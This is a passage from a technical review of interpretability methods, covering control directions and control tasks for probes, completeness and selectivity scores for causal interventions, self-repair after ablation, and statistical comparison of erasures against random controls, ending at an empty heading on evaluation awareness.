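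An irrelevant direction is a weaker control when it comes from a different model. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that makes models abandon correct answers when a user objects. Projecting it out of Qwen2.5-7B reduced the share of these reversals by 4.8 percentage points. Projecting out a control direction, which had failed their validation test, reduced the share by 2.1 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

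They conclude that the intervention does more than perturb the model. But they ran the control on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may react differently to any projection, and the 2.7-point gap is only about the size of its standard error. The outcome is again a behaviour, and here the intervention improved it. An equivalent test for a performance loss would involve projecting out both directions in the same model.

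### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, invented an irrelevant property for testing probes. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, which it kept in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT:

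| Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer does almost as well on meaningless ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about how ELMo represents parts of speech. The gap between accuracy on real and meaningless tags can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate on real tags than one on the first, at 96.6%, but its gap was larger, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead may come from easier access to each word's identity.

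Li and colleagues dispute the assumption that representations cannot encode a random task. Their method, which probes the model by prompting it, scored 74.48% on random tags, only about 20 points lower than on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it was the worst of the probes Li and colleagues compared, although their other tests suggested the opposite. Each random tag depends only on the word, and representations encode words, so some of the score on random tags reflects the representation rather than the probe.

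The same fact makes control tasks awkward for erasure. Elazar and colleagues argue that erasing random tags removes the ability to tell arbitrary words apart, which is central to predicting words and closely related to part of speech. A large loss from erasing the tags would therefore not cast doubt on the result for part of speech. The random tags are indeed relevant to the task, but they are still useful as a demanding control. Erasing linguistic properties did more damage than erasing the tags, and this difference is harder to attribute to a general loss of word identity than a difference from removing random directions would be.

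A control label is most useful if it preserves the suspected alternative explanation but removes the target property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which representations from a model's written reasoning will work as patches. Representations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among representations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

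The same idea would help address the worry that erasing part of speech also erases word frequency. A researcher could sort words into 12 frequency bands, erase the bands instead of the 12 coarse parts of speech, and compare the losses.

### Arbitrary outputs for interventions

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted control tasks to interventions. They used 29 linguistic tasks built from pairs such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". The intervention moves the first sentence's representation along one direction until it matches the second sentence's value there. The score is the change in log-odds:

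score = log [p(is) / p(are)] before − log [p(is) / p(are)] after

A higher score means a larger shift towards "are". This measures a change in behaviour, not a performance loss.

For the control, Arora and colleagues kept the two groups of sentences but replaced the expected words with "dog" and "give". No model has a reason to continue a singular subject with "dog" and a plural one with "give", so a method that can produce this pattern is imposing it on the model. They subtracted the control score from the original one. The table gives results for three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models:

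| Method for finding the direction | 14M: raw | 14M: adjusted | 1B: raw | 1B: adjusted | 6.9B: raw | 6.9B: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of averages | 1.04 | 1.24 | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS, which searches for the direction that best produces the desired words, has by far the highest raw scores. After the adjustment, it scores below the probe in the 1B model and below both other methods in the 6.9B model. Arora and colleagues attribute much of its advantage to its access to the model's outputs during training. Comparing DAS with random directions could not have shown this, because DAS scores more than 100 times as high as they do in every model.

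The choice between "dog" and "give" in this control still depends on whether the input is singular or plural, so DAS can use real information about number and only has to connect it to arbitrary words. The control therefore tests whether a method can force an output, but not whether it can exploit an arbitrary grouping of the inputs, which Hewitt and Liang's random tags do test.

A researcher who chooses heads or directions because removing them does the most harm could run a similar control by repeating the search with an arbitrary target, such as lowering the probability of "dog" after singular subjects.

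### Is any task unrelated?

Almost every language task requires a model to recognise words and keep track of their order. An "unrelated" task may therefore use the target property too. In that case, comparing the two losses gives

difference = (use of the property in the main task − use in the other task) + (generic damage to the main task − generic damage to the other task)

If the main task and the unrelated task both rely heavily on a property, removing it can harm them equally. Erasing word identity, for example, would ruin both copying and arithmetic, but this wouldn't mean that copying doesn't need word identity. A small difference in harm therefore shows only that the intervention doesn't affect the main task clearly more than the unrelated one.

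Choosing a closely related task reduces this problem. For grammatical number, a researcher could use the same sentences and ask the model to choose between "had" and "will", a choice that does not depend on number. The two tasks would share words, length and position, and would probably need much of the same processing.

One task may be more fragile than the other, so the researcher needs to measure how much general disturbance harms each. They can apply random perturbations of several strengths and plot the increase in the main task's loss against the increase in the second task's. Suppose that perturbations that raise the second task's loss by 0.1 nats usually raise the main task's by 0.3. If the targeted intervention raises the second task's loss by 0.1 and the main task's by 0.4, only 0.1 of the main task's increase needs a special explanation, rather than the full 0.3 difference between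 the tasks. This works even when the relationship is curved, provided that some perturbations harm the second task about as much as the targeted intervention does.

The argument from double dissociation also assumed that more damage never helps, and this is not strictly true. Removing some of Huang's random sets of heads slightly improved copying. Kadlec and van Rooij recommend a stronger pattern called a reversed association, which is sufficient to infer at least two underlying processes. It needs at least three conditions, as in this invented example:

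| Intervention | Loss on the main task | Loss on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Weak random perturbation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Strong random perturbation | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Targeted erasure | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Both losses rise from the weak perturbation to the strong one, but from the strong perturbation to the erasure, one rises and the other falls. If each loss moves in a consistent direction as damage increases, the amount of damage alone cannot explain both changes, even if damage helps one task and hurts the other. The erasure must therefore do something that the random perturbations do not. It could be removing the target property, or a correlated property that the main task needs more.

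## Did the intervention change the target property and little else?

If a targeted erasure harms performance on a task far more than random perturbations do, it has removed something the task needs, though not necessarily the target property. Researchers can find out what it removed by examining the edited vectors directly. Canby and colleagues (2024, final version December 2025) propose two scores for this. Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes the target property, and selectivity measures how little it changes other properties.

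### Scoring an edit with independent probes

The test uses Wikipedia sentences built like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model should assign a higher probability to "locks" than to "lock". The target property is the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy". The other property is the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys", which does not affect the correct verb form.

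Canby and colleagues use validation probes to measure both properties, the number of the subject and the number of the noun before the verb. They train these probes only on unedited vectors, and on different sentences from those used to train the probes that guide the interventions. The two properties are correlated in ordinary text. In the test set, the noun before the verb is singular in about 86% of sentences with a singular subject and 71% of those with a plural one. Canby and colleagues therefore train the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two properties are independent. In the final layer, the probes identify the subject's number with 97.3% accuracy and the other noun's with 94.4%.

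A validation probe gives a probability to each value of a property. To compare two sets of probabilities P and Q, Canby and colleagues use the total variation distance:

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|

Completeness depends on what the intervention was meant to do. A counterfactual intervention sets the property to another value, such as plural for a singular subject, so the probe should afterwards give that value a probability of 1. A removal should leave the probe with no preference among the k possible values. The scores are

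completeness (counterfactual) = 1 − δ(after, certainty of the new value)

completeness (removal) = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × δ(after, equal probabilities)

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before)/m

where "before" and "after" are the probe's probabilities before and after the edit, and m is the largest distance from "before" that any edit could cause. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

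Suppose an intervention is meant to make a singular subject plural, and the probe afterwards gives plural a probability of 0.9. The distance from certainty is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. Suppose also the probability that the other noun is singular falls from 0.8 to 0.24, a distance of 0.56 out of a possible 0.8. Selectivity is then 1 − 0.56/0.8 = 0.3. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, 2 × 0.9 × 0.3/1.2 = 0.45, which is lower than their ordinary average of 0.6. The harmonic mean is useful here because it penalises lopsided scores, and an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity.

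A completeness of 0.3 with a selectivity of 0.9 would also give 0.45, but the results would need to be interpreted differently. When completeness is high and selectivity is low, performance may fall because the intervention changed the other noun's number. When completeness is low, the subject's number largely survives, so stable performance is weak evidence about whether the model uses it. Interpreting a performance loss therefore requires both scores, not just their mean.

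The selectivity scale also penalizes destructive edits too lightly. Suppose a removal sets every vector to zero, and both probes then give each value a probability of one half. Completeness is perfect. If the probe for the other noun was certain before the edit, its probabilities move by 0.5 out of a possible 1, so selectivity is 0.5 and reliability is 0.67. Selectivity reaches zero only if the edit reverses the other property.

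### Six interventions in five models

Canby and colleagues tested two removal methods, both linear. The first, INLP, removed at most 40 directions, far fewer than the hundreds that Elazar and colleagues removed. The second, RLACE, searches for a projection that leaves a linear probe as little usable information as possible.

The other four methods were counterfactual. AlterRep is linear and uses the probes that INLP trains, but it moves each vector to the side of their boundaries that corresponds to the new value. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack are adversarial attacks, techniques for fooling a classifier with small changes to its input. Each uses a nonlinear probe trained on the property and changes each coordinate of the vector by at most ε so that the probe predicts the new value.

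The table gives each method's reliability in the final layer at its best strength. Canby and colleagues ran only three of the methods on the two largest models to save compute.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (linear removal) | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE (linear removal) | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep (linear counterfactual) | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
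| FGSM (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack (nonlinear counterfactual) | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

Five of the eight removal scores are below the 0.67 that zeroing every vector could earn.

The fair comparison between linear and nonlinear methods is AlterRep against the three attacks, since all four are counterfactual. The attacks are more reliable in every model except BERT. They are also more reliable than the linear methods in earlier layers, with BERT's last three layers as the only exception. The closest comparison between removal and counterfactual interventions is INLP against AlterRep, which use the same probes. AlterRep scores higher in BERT and GPT-2, and INLP scores higher in all three Pythia models. None of the six methods is a nonlinear removal, so the large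 gap between INLP and the attacks could arise because INLP is linear or because it removes information.

In an earlier version of the paper, Canby and colleagues tested only BERT. They rated removal far less reliable than counterfactual interventions at every layer, suggested that the most serious criticisms of causal probing applied mainly to removal, and recommended linear methods for later layers. With four more models, neither the low rating of removal nor the advice to use linear methods holds in general. In the abstract of the published version, they conclude that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones, and they no longer rank removal below counterfactual methods.

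Both versions report that making an intervention stronger, by removing more directions or allowing larger changes, generally raises completeness and lowers selectivity. Overlap between directions would produce this pattern. If the directions for two properties have a cosine of 0.5, moving a vector 4 units along one also moves it 2 units along the other. The linear removal methods tended to keep selectivity high but had lower completeness, while the attacks mostly achieved high completeness with little loss of selectivity.

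Canby and colleagues also measured performance loss directly, as the drop in accuracy (the share of sentences for which the model prefers the right verb). More complete interventions caused larger drops, which they take as a sign that completeness matters. But a stronger intervention increases both completeness and generic damage, so this relationship alone can't show which of them caused the loss. For the attacks, accuracy kept falling after reliability peaked, when completeness was nearly perfect and selectivity was getting worse. The largest performance loss therefore came at a setting that caused more collateral damage than necessary.

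### Removing a value or setting the opposite one

Counterfactual interventions have an advantage that the reliability score does not include. BERT originally chooses the right verb in 98.62% of sentences. A model with no information about the subject's number would score about 50% by guessing, or 70% by always choosing the singular, because 69.8% of the subjects are singular. A model whose vectors have been wrecked would score about the same. If the model uses the subject's number and the intervention is complete, the expected accuracies are:

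| Intervention | The edit changes only the subject's number | The edit wrecks the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | about 50% to 70% | about 50% to 70% |
| Setting the opposite value | near 0% | about 50% to 70% |

Successfully removing a property can affect the model's choice of verb in the same way as destroying the representation. A successful counterfactual intervention makes the model consistently choose the wrong verb, which random damage is very unlikely to do. In BERT, GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, the counterfactual methods reduced accuracy to zero or nearly zero. This is good evidence that general damage alone doesn't explain the effect, and a removal experiment with the same two choices could not have provided it.

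A reversed answer can still mislead, because an edit may force the new verb without going through the subject's number. This is easiest in the final layer, where the output layer multiplies the vector by a set of weights for each word. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use this as a method. To turn "is" into "are", they move the vector along

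d = w(are) − w(is)

where w(are) and w(is) are the two words' output weights. They prove that no other change of the same length in the final layer raises the lead of "are" over "is" by more. The method, called HDMI, needs no probe. But it would work just as well for "dog" and "give", so the new verb is no evidence that the model uses number. The better test is to edit an earlier layer and check that other words which depend on number change too.

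### Can probes judge interventions built from probes?

The framework's main weakness is that it uses probes to test whether an intervention built from another probe has worked. Training the probes on separate sentences prevents the test probes from reproducing the other probe's accidental errors, but they may all rely on the same features, while the model may use different ones.

Suppose a model encodes grammatical number twice, as h = (3n, n), where n is 1 for singular and −1 for plural. A linear probe with the widest margin scores each vector by 3h₁ + h₂, so it gives a singular subject 3×3 + 1 = 10. An intervention that reverses only the first coordinate turns (3, 1) into (−3, 1), and the score becomes −8. An independent validation probe trained in the same way will also confidently classify the subject as plural, so completeness is high. But if later layers use only the second coordinate,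 they still get the right number, and the model's performance will not change. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number.

Edited vectors may also be off-distribution for the validation probe, which was trained only on natural ones. An attack that changes each coordinate only slightly can still move a vector a long way. Changing each of 768 coordinates by 0.1 moves the vector a distance of 0.1 × √768, or about 2.8. The probe will still return a probability, but its training does not ensure that this probability matches what later layers will extract from the vector.

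Canby and colleagues tested whether nonlinear validation probes favour nonlinear interventions by repeating the layer-by-layer comparison in BERT and Pythia 160M with linear probes. The order of the methods was very similar, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's last layers shrank. The kind of validation probe therefore does not explain the ranking, but this check cannot reveal a feature that both kinds of probe fail to detect.

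HDMI offers a partial check from outside, because its direction comes from the model's output weights. Khorasani and colleagues applied it to the same collection of sentences and scored it with validation probes:

| Method | Llama-3-8B: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability | Pythia 70M: completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
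| AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| PGD | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

HDMI's high completeness means that moving a vector towards the other verb also changed the grammatical number that a validation probe predicted from it. The probe and the output weights therefore respond to related directions in the final layer. This makes the invented example with two separate coordinates less likely to apply in that layer, but no less likely in earlier ones.

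The other rows weaken the claim that nonlinear methods are almost always better. AlterRep scores well above both attacks in Llama but below them in Pythia 70M. FGSM scores only 0.61 in Pythia 70M, while its lowest score in the three larger models that Canby and colleagues tested was 0.92. The scores are not fully comparable, because Khorasani and colleagues counted the absence of a noun before the verb as a third value of the other property. They also report that some interventional probes in Pythia 70M reached only about 70% accuracy on other tasks. Still, the ranking changes too much between implementations to be a good basis for choosing a method in advance, so researchers need to measure completeness and selectivity in their own experiments.

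Selectivity also covers only the properties that were measured. In Canby and colleagues' test, it covers the number of a single noun but not word frequency or sentence position. Even a perfect selectivity score can be uninformative. In one of Khorasani and colleagues' grammar tasks, all four methods scored 1.00 in both models. The other property in that task was the kind of preposition near the verb, but the sentences contained a relative clause instead of a prepositional phrase. The preposition label was therefore probably the same throughout, so an edit would have had nothing to change. The most useful property to check is one that varies in the test data and that the task plausibly needs, such as profession in the earlier example about gender.

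### When performance does not fall

An erasure must be thorough for stable performance afterward to be evidence that the model did not need the property. INLP probably fell far short of this in GPT-2. Its reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, was 0.106, so the lower of the two scores was between 0.056 and 0.106. That score was probably completeness, since the removal methods tended to have much higher selectivity than completeness. If so, INLP at its best strength left the subject's number almost as readable as before, and stable accuracy would not have been evidence about whether GPT-2 used it.

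A small remnant of a signal can be enough to preserve accuracy. Suppose the subject's grammatical number gives the right verb a lead of 4 logits over the wrong one. If an intervention removes 90% of this signal and changes nothing else, the lead falls to 0.4 logits. The right verb's probability drops from 98% to 60%, but it is still the more likely of the two, so accuracy does not change.

Complete removal at one location may also leave copies elsewhere. Canby and colleagues edit only the vector at the position of the missing verb. If they do this at an early layer, the vector for "boy" still encodes a singular subject, and attention heads in later layers can fetch the number again. A validation probe at the edited position would report a completeness near 1 because it never sees the other copy. In the simplest case, a model has two copies and either is sufficient:

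| Copies erased | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| The first | 100 |
| The second | 100 |
| Both | 50 |

If a model holds two copies of a property and can use either one, someone who erases them one at a time will wrongly conclude each time that the model does not need the property. Erasing the property at every token and every layer, as *LEACE* did for part of speech across layers, avoids this mistake, but each erasure adds generic damage.

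### Self-repair

Backup heads, which take over from a disabled head, are one case of self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that, in models recalling facts, ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Some models acquire backups through dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, but the effect appeared even in models trained without it. Ablating a layer usually affected only a few later layers, so the compensation was localized.

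Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads on the full range of training text rather than on a single task. They found self-repair in all the model families and sizes they tested. It restored only part of the head's direct effect. The amount also varied greatly between prompts, and on some of them the later layers overcorrected. The figure of 0.7 that Heimersheim and Nanda cite for backup heads therefore describes one case and can't be used as a general correction factor.

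Part of the repair happens without a backup component. Before the output layer, a step called LayerNorm divides each vector by the spread of its coordinates. If ablating a head reduces that spread, LayerNorm divides by a smaller number, and the contributions of the other components grow. Suppose the right answer leads by 8 logits, 2 from the head and 6 from other components, and ablating the head reduces the spread from 10 to 8. The other components now contribute 6 × 10/8 = 7.5, so the lead falls by 0.5 instead of 2. If they had originally contributed 9, they would now contribute 11.25 and the lead would rise from 11 to 11.25, so rescaling alone can cause overcorrection.

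Rushing and Nanda trace another part of the repair to an effect in small sets of neurons that they call Anti-Erasure. *The Hydra Effect* describes a related effect in late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely next word. When an ablation makes that word less likely, these blocks may lower its score by less, which would offset some of the ablation's effect. It is unsettled why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda point to evidence that each layer refines a running prediction, in which case later layers would correct an ablation's effects much as they correct other errors.

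To see whether self-repair is hiding an effect, a researcher can run the ablation twice, once with later components free to respond and once with their outputs and LayerNorm's divisor frozen at their pre-ablation values. If performance falls only in the second run, the component contributed to the answer and the rest of the model made up for its loss. However, the frozen outputs were computed for a different vector, so the second run can itself create unfamiliar combinations. Checking individual prompts also helps, because partial repair on some and overcorrection on others can average out to almost no change.

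These experiments ablated heads and layers, so they do not measure how well a model recovers a lost property. The closest evidence is that BERT rebuilt part-of-speech information after Elazar and colleagues erased it from earlier layers. Here too, a probe applied only at the edited layer would have missed the recovery.

### Reading the loss with both scores

The same change in performance can support different conclusions, depending on what the edit did to the vectors:

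| Completeness | Selectivity | If performance falls | If performance holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Loss of the property is a likely cause, if controls rule out an unfamiliar vector | The model probably did not need this copy, unless later layers repaired the loss |
| High | Low | Loss of another property may be the cause | The model probably needed neither this copy nor what was removed with it, with the same exception |
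| Low | High | Loss of the property can explain little of the fall | Nothing follows about the property |
| Low | Low | Collateral damage is a likely cause | Nothing follows about the property |

Low selectivity makes a drop in performance harder to interpret, but it does not weaken a null result. If a model performs equally well after the subject's number and several other properties are removed from a vector, it probably did not need any of them from that vector. Low completeness undermines conclusions from either result. If a probe can still recover the property almost perfectly, a large drop cannot be due to the loss of that property, and stable performance may only mean that the model kept using it.

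A researcher can strengthen a null result by applying the same erasure to a task that clearly requires the property. Suppose erasing grammatical number doesn't change a model's summaries of news articles. If the model also still chooses correctly between singular and plural verbs, the erasure probably failed. If it now often chooses the wrong form, the unchanged summaries are much stronger evidence that summarizing doesn't depend on grammatical number.

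By these standards, Elazar and colleagues' result for phrase boundaries is easier to interpret than most null results. The erasure removed nearly all linear traces, and it took place after BERT's last layer, so no attention head could retrieve another copy of the information and no later layer could compensate. Any remaining nonlinear traces would also be much less useful to the output layer than to another transformer layer. If accuracy had stayed stable after an erasure at layer 5, that would have been much weaker evidence.

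## How should the comparison be analysed, and which claims has it blocked?

Even when an erasure is complete and selective, a researcher still has to work out how far the loss it causes exceeds the loss under the controls. In an invented experiment, a researcher erases grammatical number from a model's representations, then tests the model on choosing between "is" and "are" and on naming a landmark's city. The researcher repeats both tests with 199 control directions, each matched to the erasure. Loss is the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, measured in nats.

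| Intervention | Loss on the verb task | Loss on the city task |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing number | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average of 199 controls | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Difference | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The raw fall of 0.60 cuts the right verb's probability by about 45%. This shows that the erasure does harm, but not why.

The difference of 0.25 is 42% of the raw fall, and it estimates how much of the harm depends on the erased direction. The other 58% also occurs under a typical control. The 0.25 includes the loss of anything else the direction carried, such as information correlated with number.

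Three of the 199 controls lowered performance on the verb task by 0.60 or more, so p = (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02. This p-value is not the probability that the model ignores grammatical number, and it does not measure the size of the effect.

The city task adds a check on whether the harm is specific. Without the controls, the erasure seems to hurt the verb task by 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 more than the city task. But the controls also hurt the verb task more, by 0.35 − 0.18 = 0.17, so part of the gap arises because the verb task is more fragile. The difference of differences removes that part:

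(0.60 − 0.35) − (0.20 − 0.18) = 0.23

The 0.40 gap between the two tasks needs its own p-value. The researcher calculates the same gap for every control and counts how many are at least 0.40. If 11 are, p = 12/200 = 0.06. The researcher would then have fairly good evidence that the erasure hurts the verb task more than controls do, but weaker evidence that the extra harm is specific to that task, much as Huang found for copying.

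### When the subtraction misleads

Subtracting losses assumes that they are additive, but losses in nats often aren't. Suppose the model is choosing between two verbs and the correct verb leads by 2 logits, with 1 logit coming from grammatical number and 1 from other information. Generic damage removes the other information, while the erasure removes both.

| What the model loses | Remaining lead (logits) | Loss (nats) |
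|---|---|---|
| Number only | 1 | 0.19 |
| Other information only (control) | 1 | 0.19 |
| Both (erasure) | 0 | 0.57 |

The erasure raises the loss by 0.38 nats more than the control does. This is the effect of losing number in a model that is already damaged, and it is twice the increase that losing number alone would cause. In logits, the difference is 1 whether or not the model is already damaged, so a researcher who works in nats should repeat the analysis in logits and see whether the conclusion holds.

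The generic damage from the erasure may also differ from that of the controls by a constant ratio across tasks, rather than a constant amount. In the main example, the erasure did 0.20/0.18 = 1.11 times as much damage as the average control on the city task. If the same ratio applied to generic damage on the verb task, that damage would be 0.35 × 1.11 = 0.39, leaving 0.21 for the specific effect. This is close to the 0.23 from subtraction, but only because the erasure and the controls did about equal damage on the city task. If the erasure had done 0.30 there, subtraction would give 0.13 and multiplication only 0.02. A claim that holds under only one of these calculations needs better-matched controls.

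Neither calculation works once performance has reached its floor, as it had when Elazar and colleagues erased dependency labels in the masked setting.

### Four design choices

A researcher who picks a direction because it does a lot of damage should measure that damage on other data. In the example, 3 of 199 control directions caused damage of at least 0.60. Someone who tried 50 such directions and kept the most damaging one would reach 0.60 slightly more than half of the time, since 1 − (196/199)⁵⁰ = 0.53. Part of that result comes from luck with the test items and disappears on new ones. The rest remains, because some arbitrary directions really are more damaging than others. The controls therefore have to go through the same search, as they did when Zhou repeated the selection of units with scrambled labels.

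Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, show how much of an edit's measured effect can disappear on new data. They studied Gemma 4, a family of Google models that sometimes get stuck in loops when listing many items, such as all 88 constellations. In the smallest model they tested, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers used to choose the edit. On 96 new answers, the edit only reduced loops from 6 to 4, removing five and introducing three. Choosing an edit by its measured effect inflates that effect in the same way whether the outcome is a behaviour, as here, or a loss of accuracy.

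Reporting only the controls' average hides how much they vary. If the 199 losses roughly follow a bell curve, three values above 0.60 imply a standard deviation of about 0.12. The standard error of the average is then 0.12/√199, or about 0.008. A researcher who reported the control loss as 0.35 ± 0.008 would place the erasure about 30 standard errors away, although it is only about two standard deviations from a typical control. The erasure should be compared with individual controls, because it also removes a single direction.

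The choice of test questions is a separate source of uncertainty. The p-value of 0.02 compares directions on one fixed set of questions, so it does not show whether the result would hold on others. Suppose there are 100 questions, and the extra loss under the erasure averages 0.25 nats with a standard deviation of 1.5 across questions. The average then has a standard error of 0.15 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.54. Running thousands more controls would barely narrow this interval, but with 400 questions it would run from 0.10 to 0.40.

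Repeated answers to one prompt do not count as separate prompts. Lazaridis and colleagues tested their edits on six new prompts, with 16 answers per prompt from each model. In the E4B model, the share of answers with loops fell by 16.7 percentage points. The confidence interval for this fall ran from 8.3 to 25.0 points when they treated the answers as independent, but from −2.1 to 49.0 when they allowed for the small number of prompts. The edit clearly helped on these prompts, but six are too few to show that it would help on others.

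Researchers should fix the significance threshold, the layer, the strength of the intervention and the measure of loss before anyone sees the results. The invented p-value of 0.02 passes at 0.05 and fails at 0.01, so a researcher who chose the threshold afterwards could report either outcome. Luo and colleagues avoided this in *SteerCheck* by setting their threshold in advance. If a researcher tries five strengths and reports the one that most favours the target, they should also try each control at five strengths and select its result in the same way.

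### Random edits that also stopped loops

Lazaridis and colleagues also compared each selected edit with five random ones. They changed the weights permanently by zeroing, reversing or amplifying the outputs of selected neurons or by switching off experts. The number of selected units ranged from two neurons in the E2B model to 1,062 in the 31B model. Each random edit applied the same operations to the same number of other units in the same layers. The table shows the number of loops in 48 new answers, with the models' written reasoning switched on or off.

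| Model and reasoning | Unedited | Selected edit | Random edits: average (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, on | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) |
| E2B, off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) |
| E4B, on | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) |
| E4B, off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) |
| 26B, on | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) |
| 26B, off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) |
| 31B, on | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) |
| 31B, off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) |

In the 26B model, switching off the three selected experts reduced the number of loops from 5 to 2, but switching off three random experts left almost the same number on average. Without this control, the reduction would have looked like modest evidence that the selected experts sustain loops. In two other settings, E2B with reasoning and 31B without it, the unedited model never looped, so no edit could have shown a benefit. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore treat the units their method finds as candidates, and claim selectivity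 only for the four settings in which the selected edit did better than all five random ones.

Even that claim rests on few random edits. If the selected edit were no different from the random ones, it would beat all five at most one time in six. If the eight settings were independent, the chance of this happening in four or more of them would be about 3%, but each edit appears in two settings. The random edits also reproduce part of the effect in some of the successful settings. In the 31B model with reasoning on, the selected edit removed 10 of 13 loops, and the random edits removed 4.6 on average. The starting figure of 13 comes from a single set of 48 answers, however, and could be unusually high.

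The same experiment includes a measure closer to performance loss, the number of different items listed per answer. With reasoning on, the unedited E2B model averaged about 53. The random edits reduced this to 47.9 and the selected edit to 39.5, so the drop from random editing was a little over a third of the drop from the selected edit. The selected edit also cut the share of answers that ended naturally from 92% to 69%, compared with 88% under the random edits. The two neurons therefore seem to help the model complete long lists, and changing them to prevent loops impairs this much more than random edits of the same size do.

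### A probe that rejects fragile states

Reasoning models often keep writing after they reach an answer. Qi and Jiang (2026), in *Prune to Probe*, tried to detect when a model could safely stop. In a version of Qwen3-8B with about 30% of its weights removed, they identified 256 MLP coordinates that seemed to keep the model writing. Once the model had given an answer, they briefly set those coordinates to zero and measured the stop margin h, the logit of the token that ends the reasoning minus the highest logit of any other token. They did the same with two random sets of coordinates, matched by number and layer, and calculated

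c = h (targeted) − the larger h of the two random sets

d = the larger change in h that either random set caused

The program stops the model if the unedited margin is already zero or more. Otherwise it requires c to be at least 6 and d to be at most 0.75. These invented states show why it needs both:

| Unedited h | Targeted h | Random h | c | d | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −1 | −7.5, −7.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 | Stop |
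| −8 | 3 | −4, −5 | 7 | 4 | Continue |
| −8 | −5 | −7.8, −7.9 | 2.8 | 0.2 | Continue |

The targeted intervention has its largest effect in the second row, but random interventions also change the margin a lot there. The program rejects that state because the model is sensitive to disturbance in general.

The outcome here is a tendency to stop rather than a performance loss. Screening out fragile states could carry over, but only if the screening and the comparison used separate random draws. If a researcher used the same draws for both and kept only the test items on which the controls did little harm, the controls would look harmless by construction, and nearly all of the loss under the erasure would seem specific.

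Qi and Jiang chose the coordinates on one set of mathematics problems, checked the method on 128 problems from another set, and fixed every threshold before testing the method on 256 more, with two runs per problem. The probe ended 86 of the 512 runs early, all with correct answers, and the method as a whole saved 2.6% of the computation spent on reasoning. It saved more than a version that replaced the targeted coordinates with a third random set, so the saving did not come merely from disturbing the model and watching the result.

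The controls and fixed criteria also ruled out stronger claims:

- The targeted coordinates affect stopping at a given moment, but permanent changes based on such effects did not make the model reliably more efficient. When Qi and Jiang changed which individual weights the compressed model kept, the result was no better than with random exchanges.
- A strong response to the probe does not mean that the answer is right. The response separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. In a smaller model answering multiple-choice questions, 71 of 190 early stops kept a wrong answer.
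- Qi and Jiang also asked whether the coordinates support distinct activities, such as checking an answer or looking for another. In a pilot with 96 states, the differences did not recur when they repeated the runs with another random seed. The pilot failed the criterion they had set, so they did not continue to a full test.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

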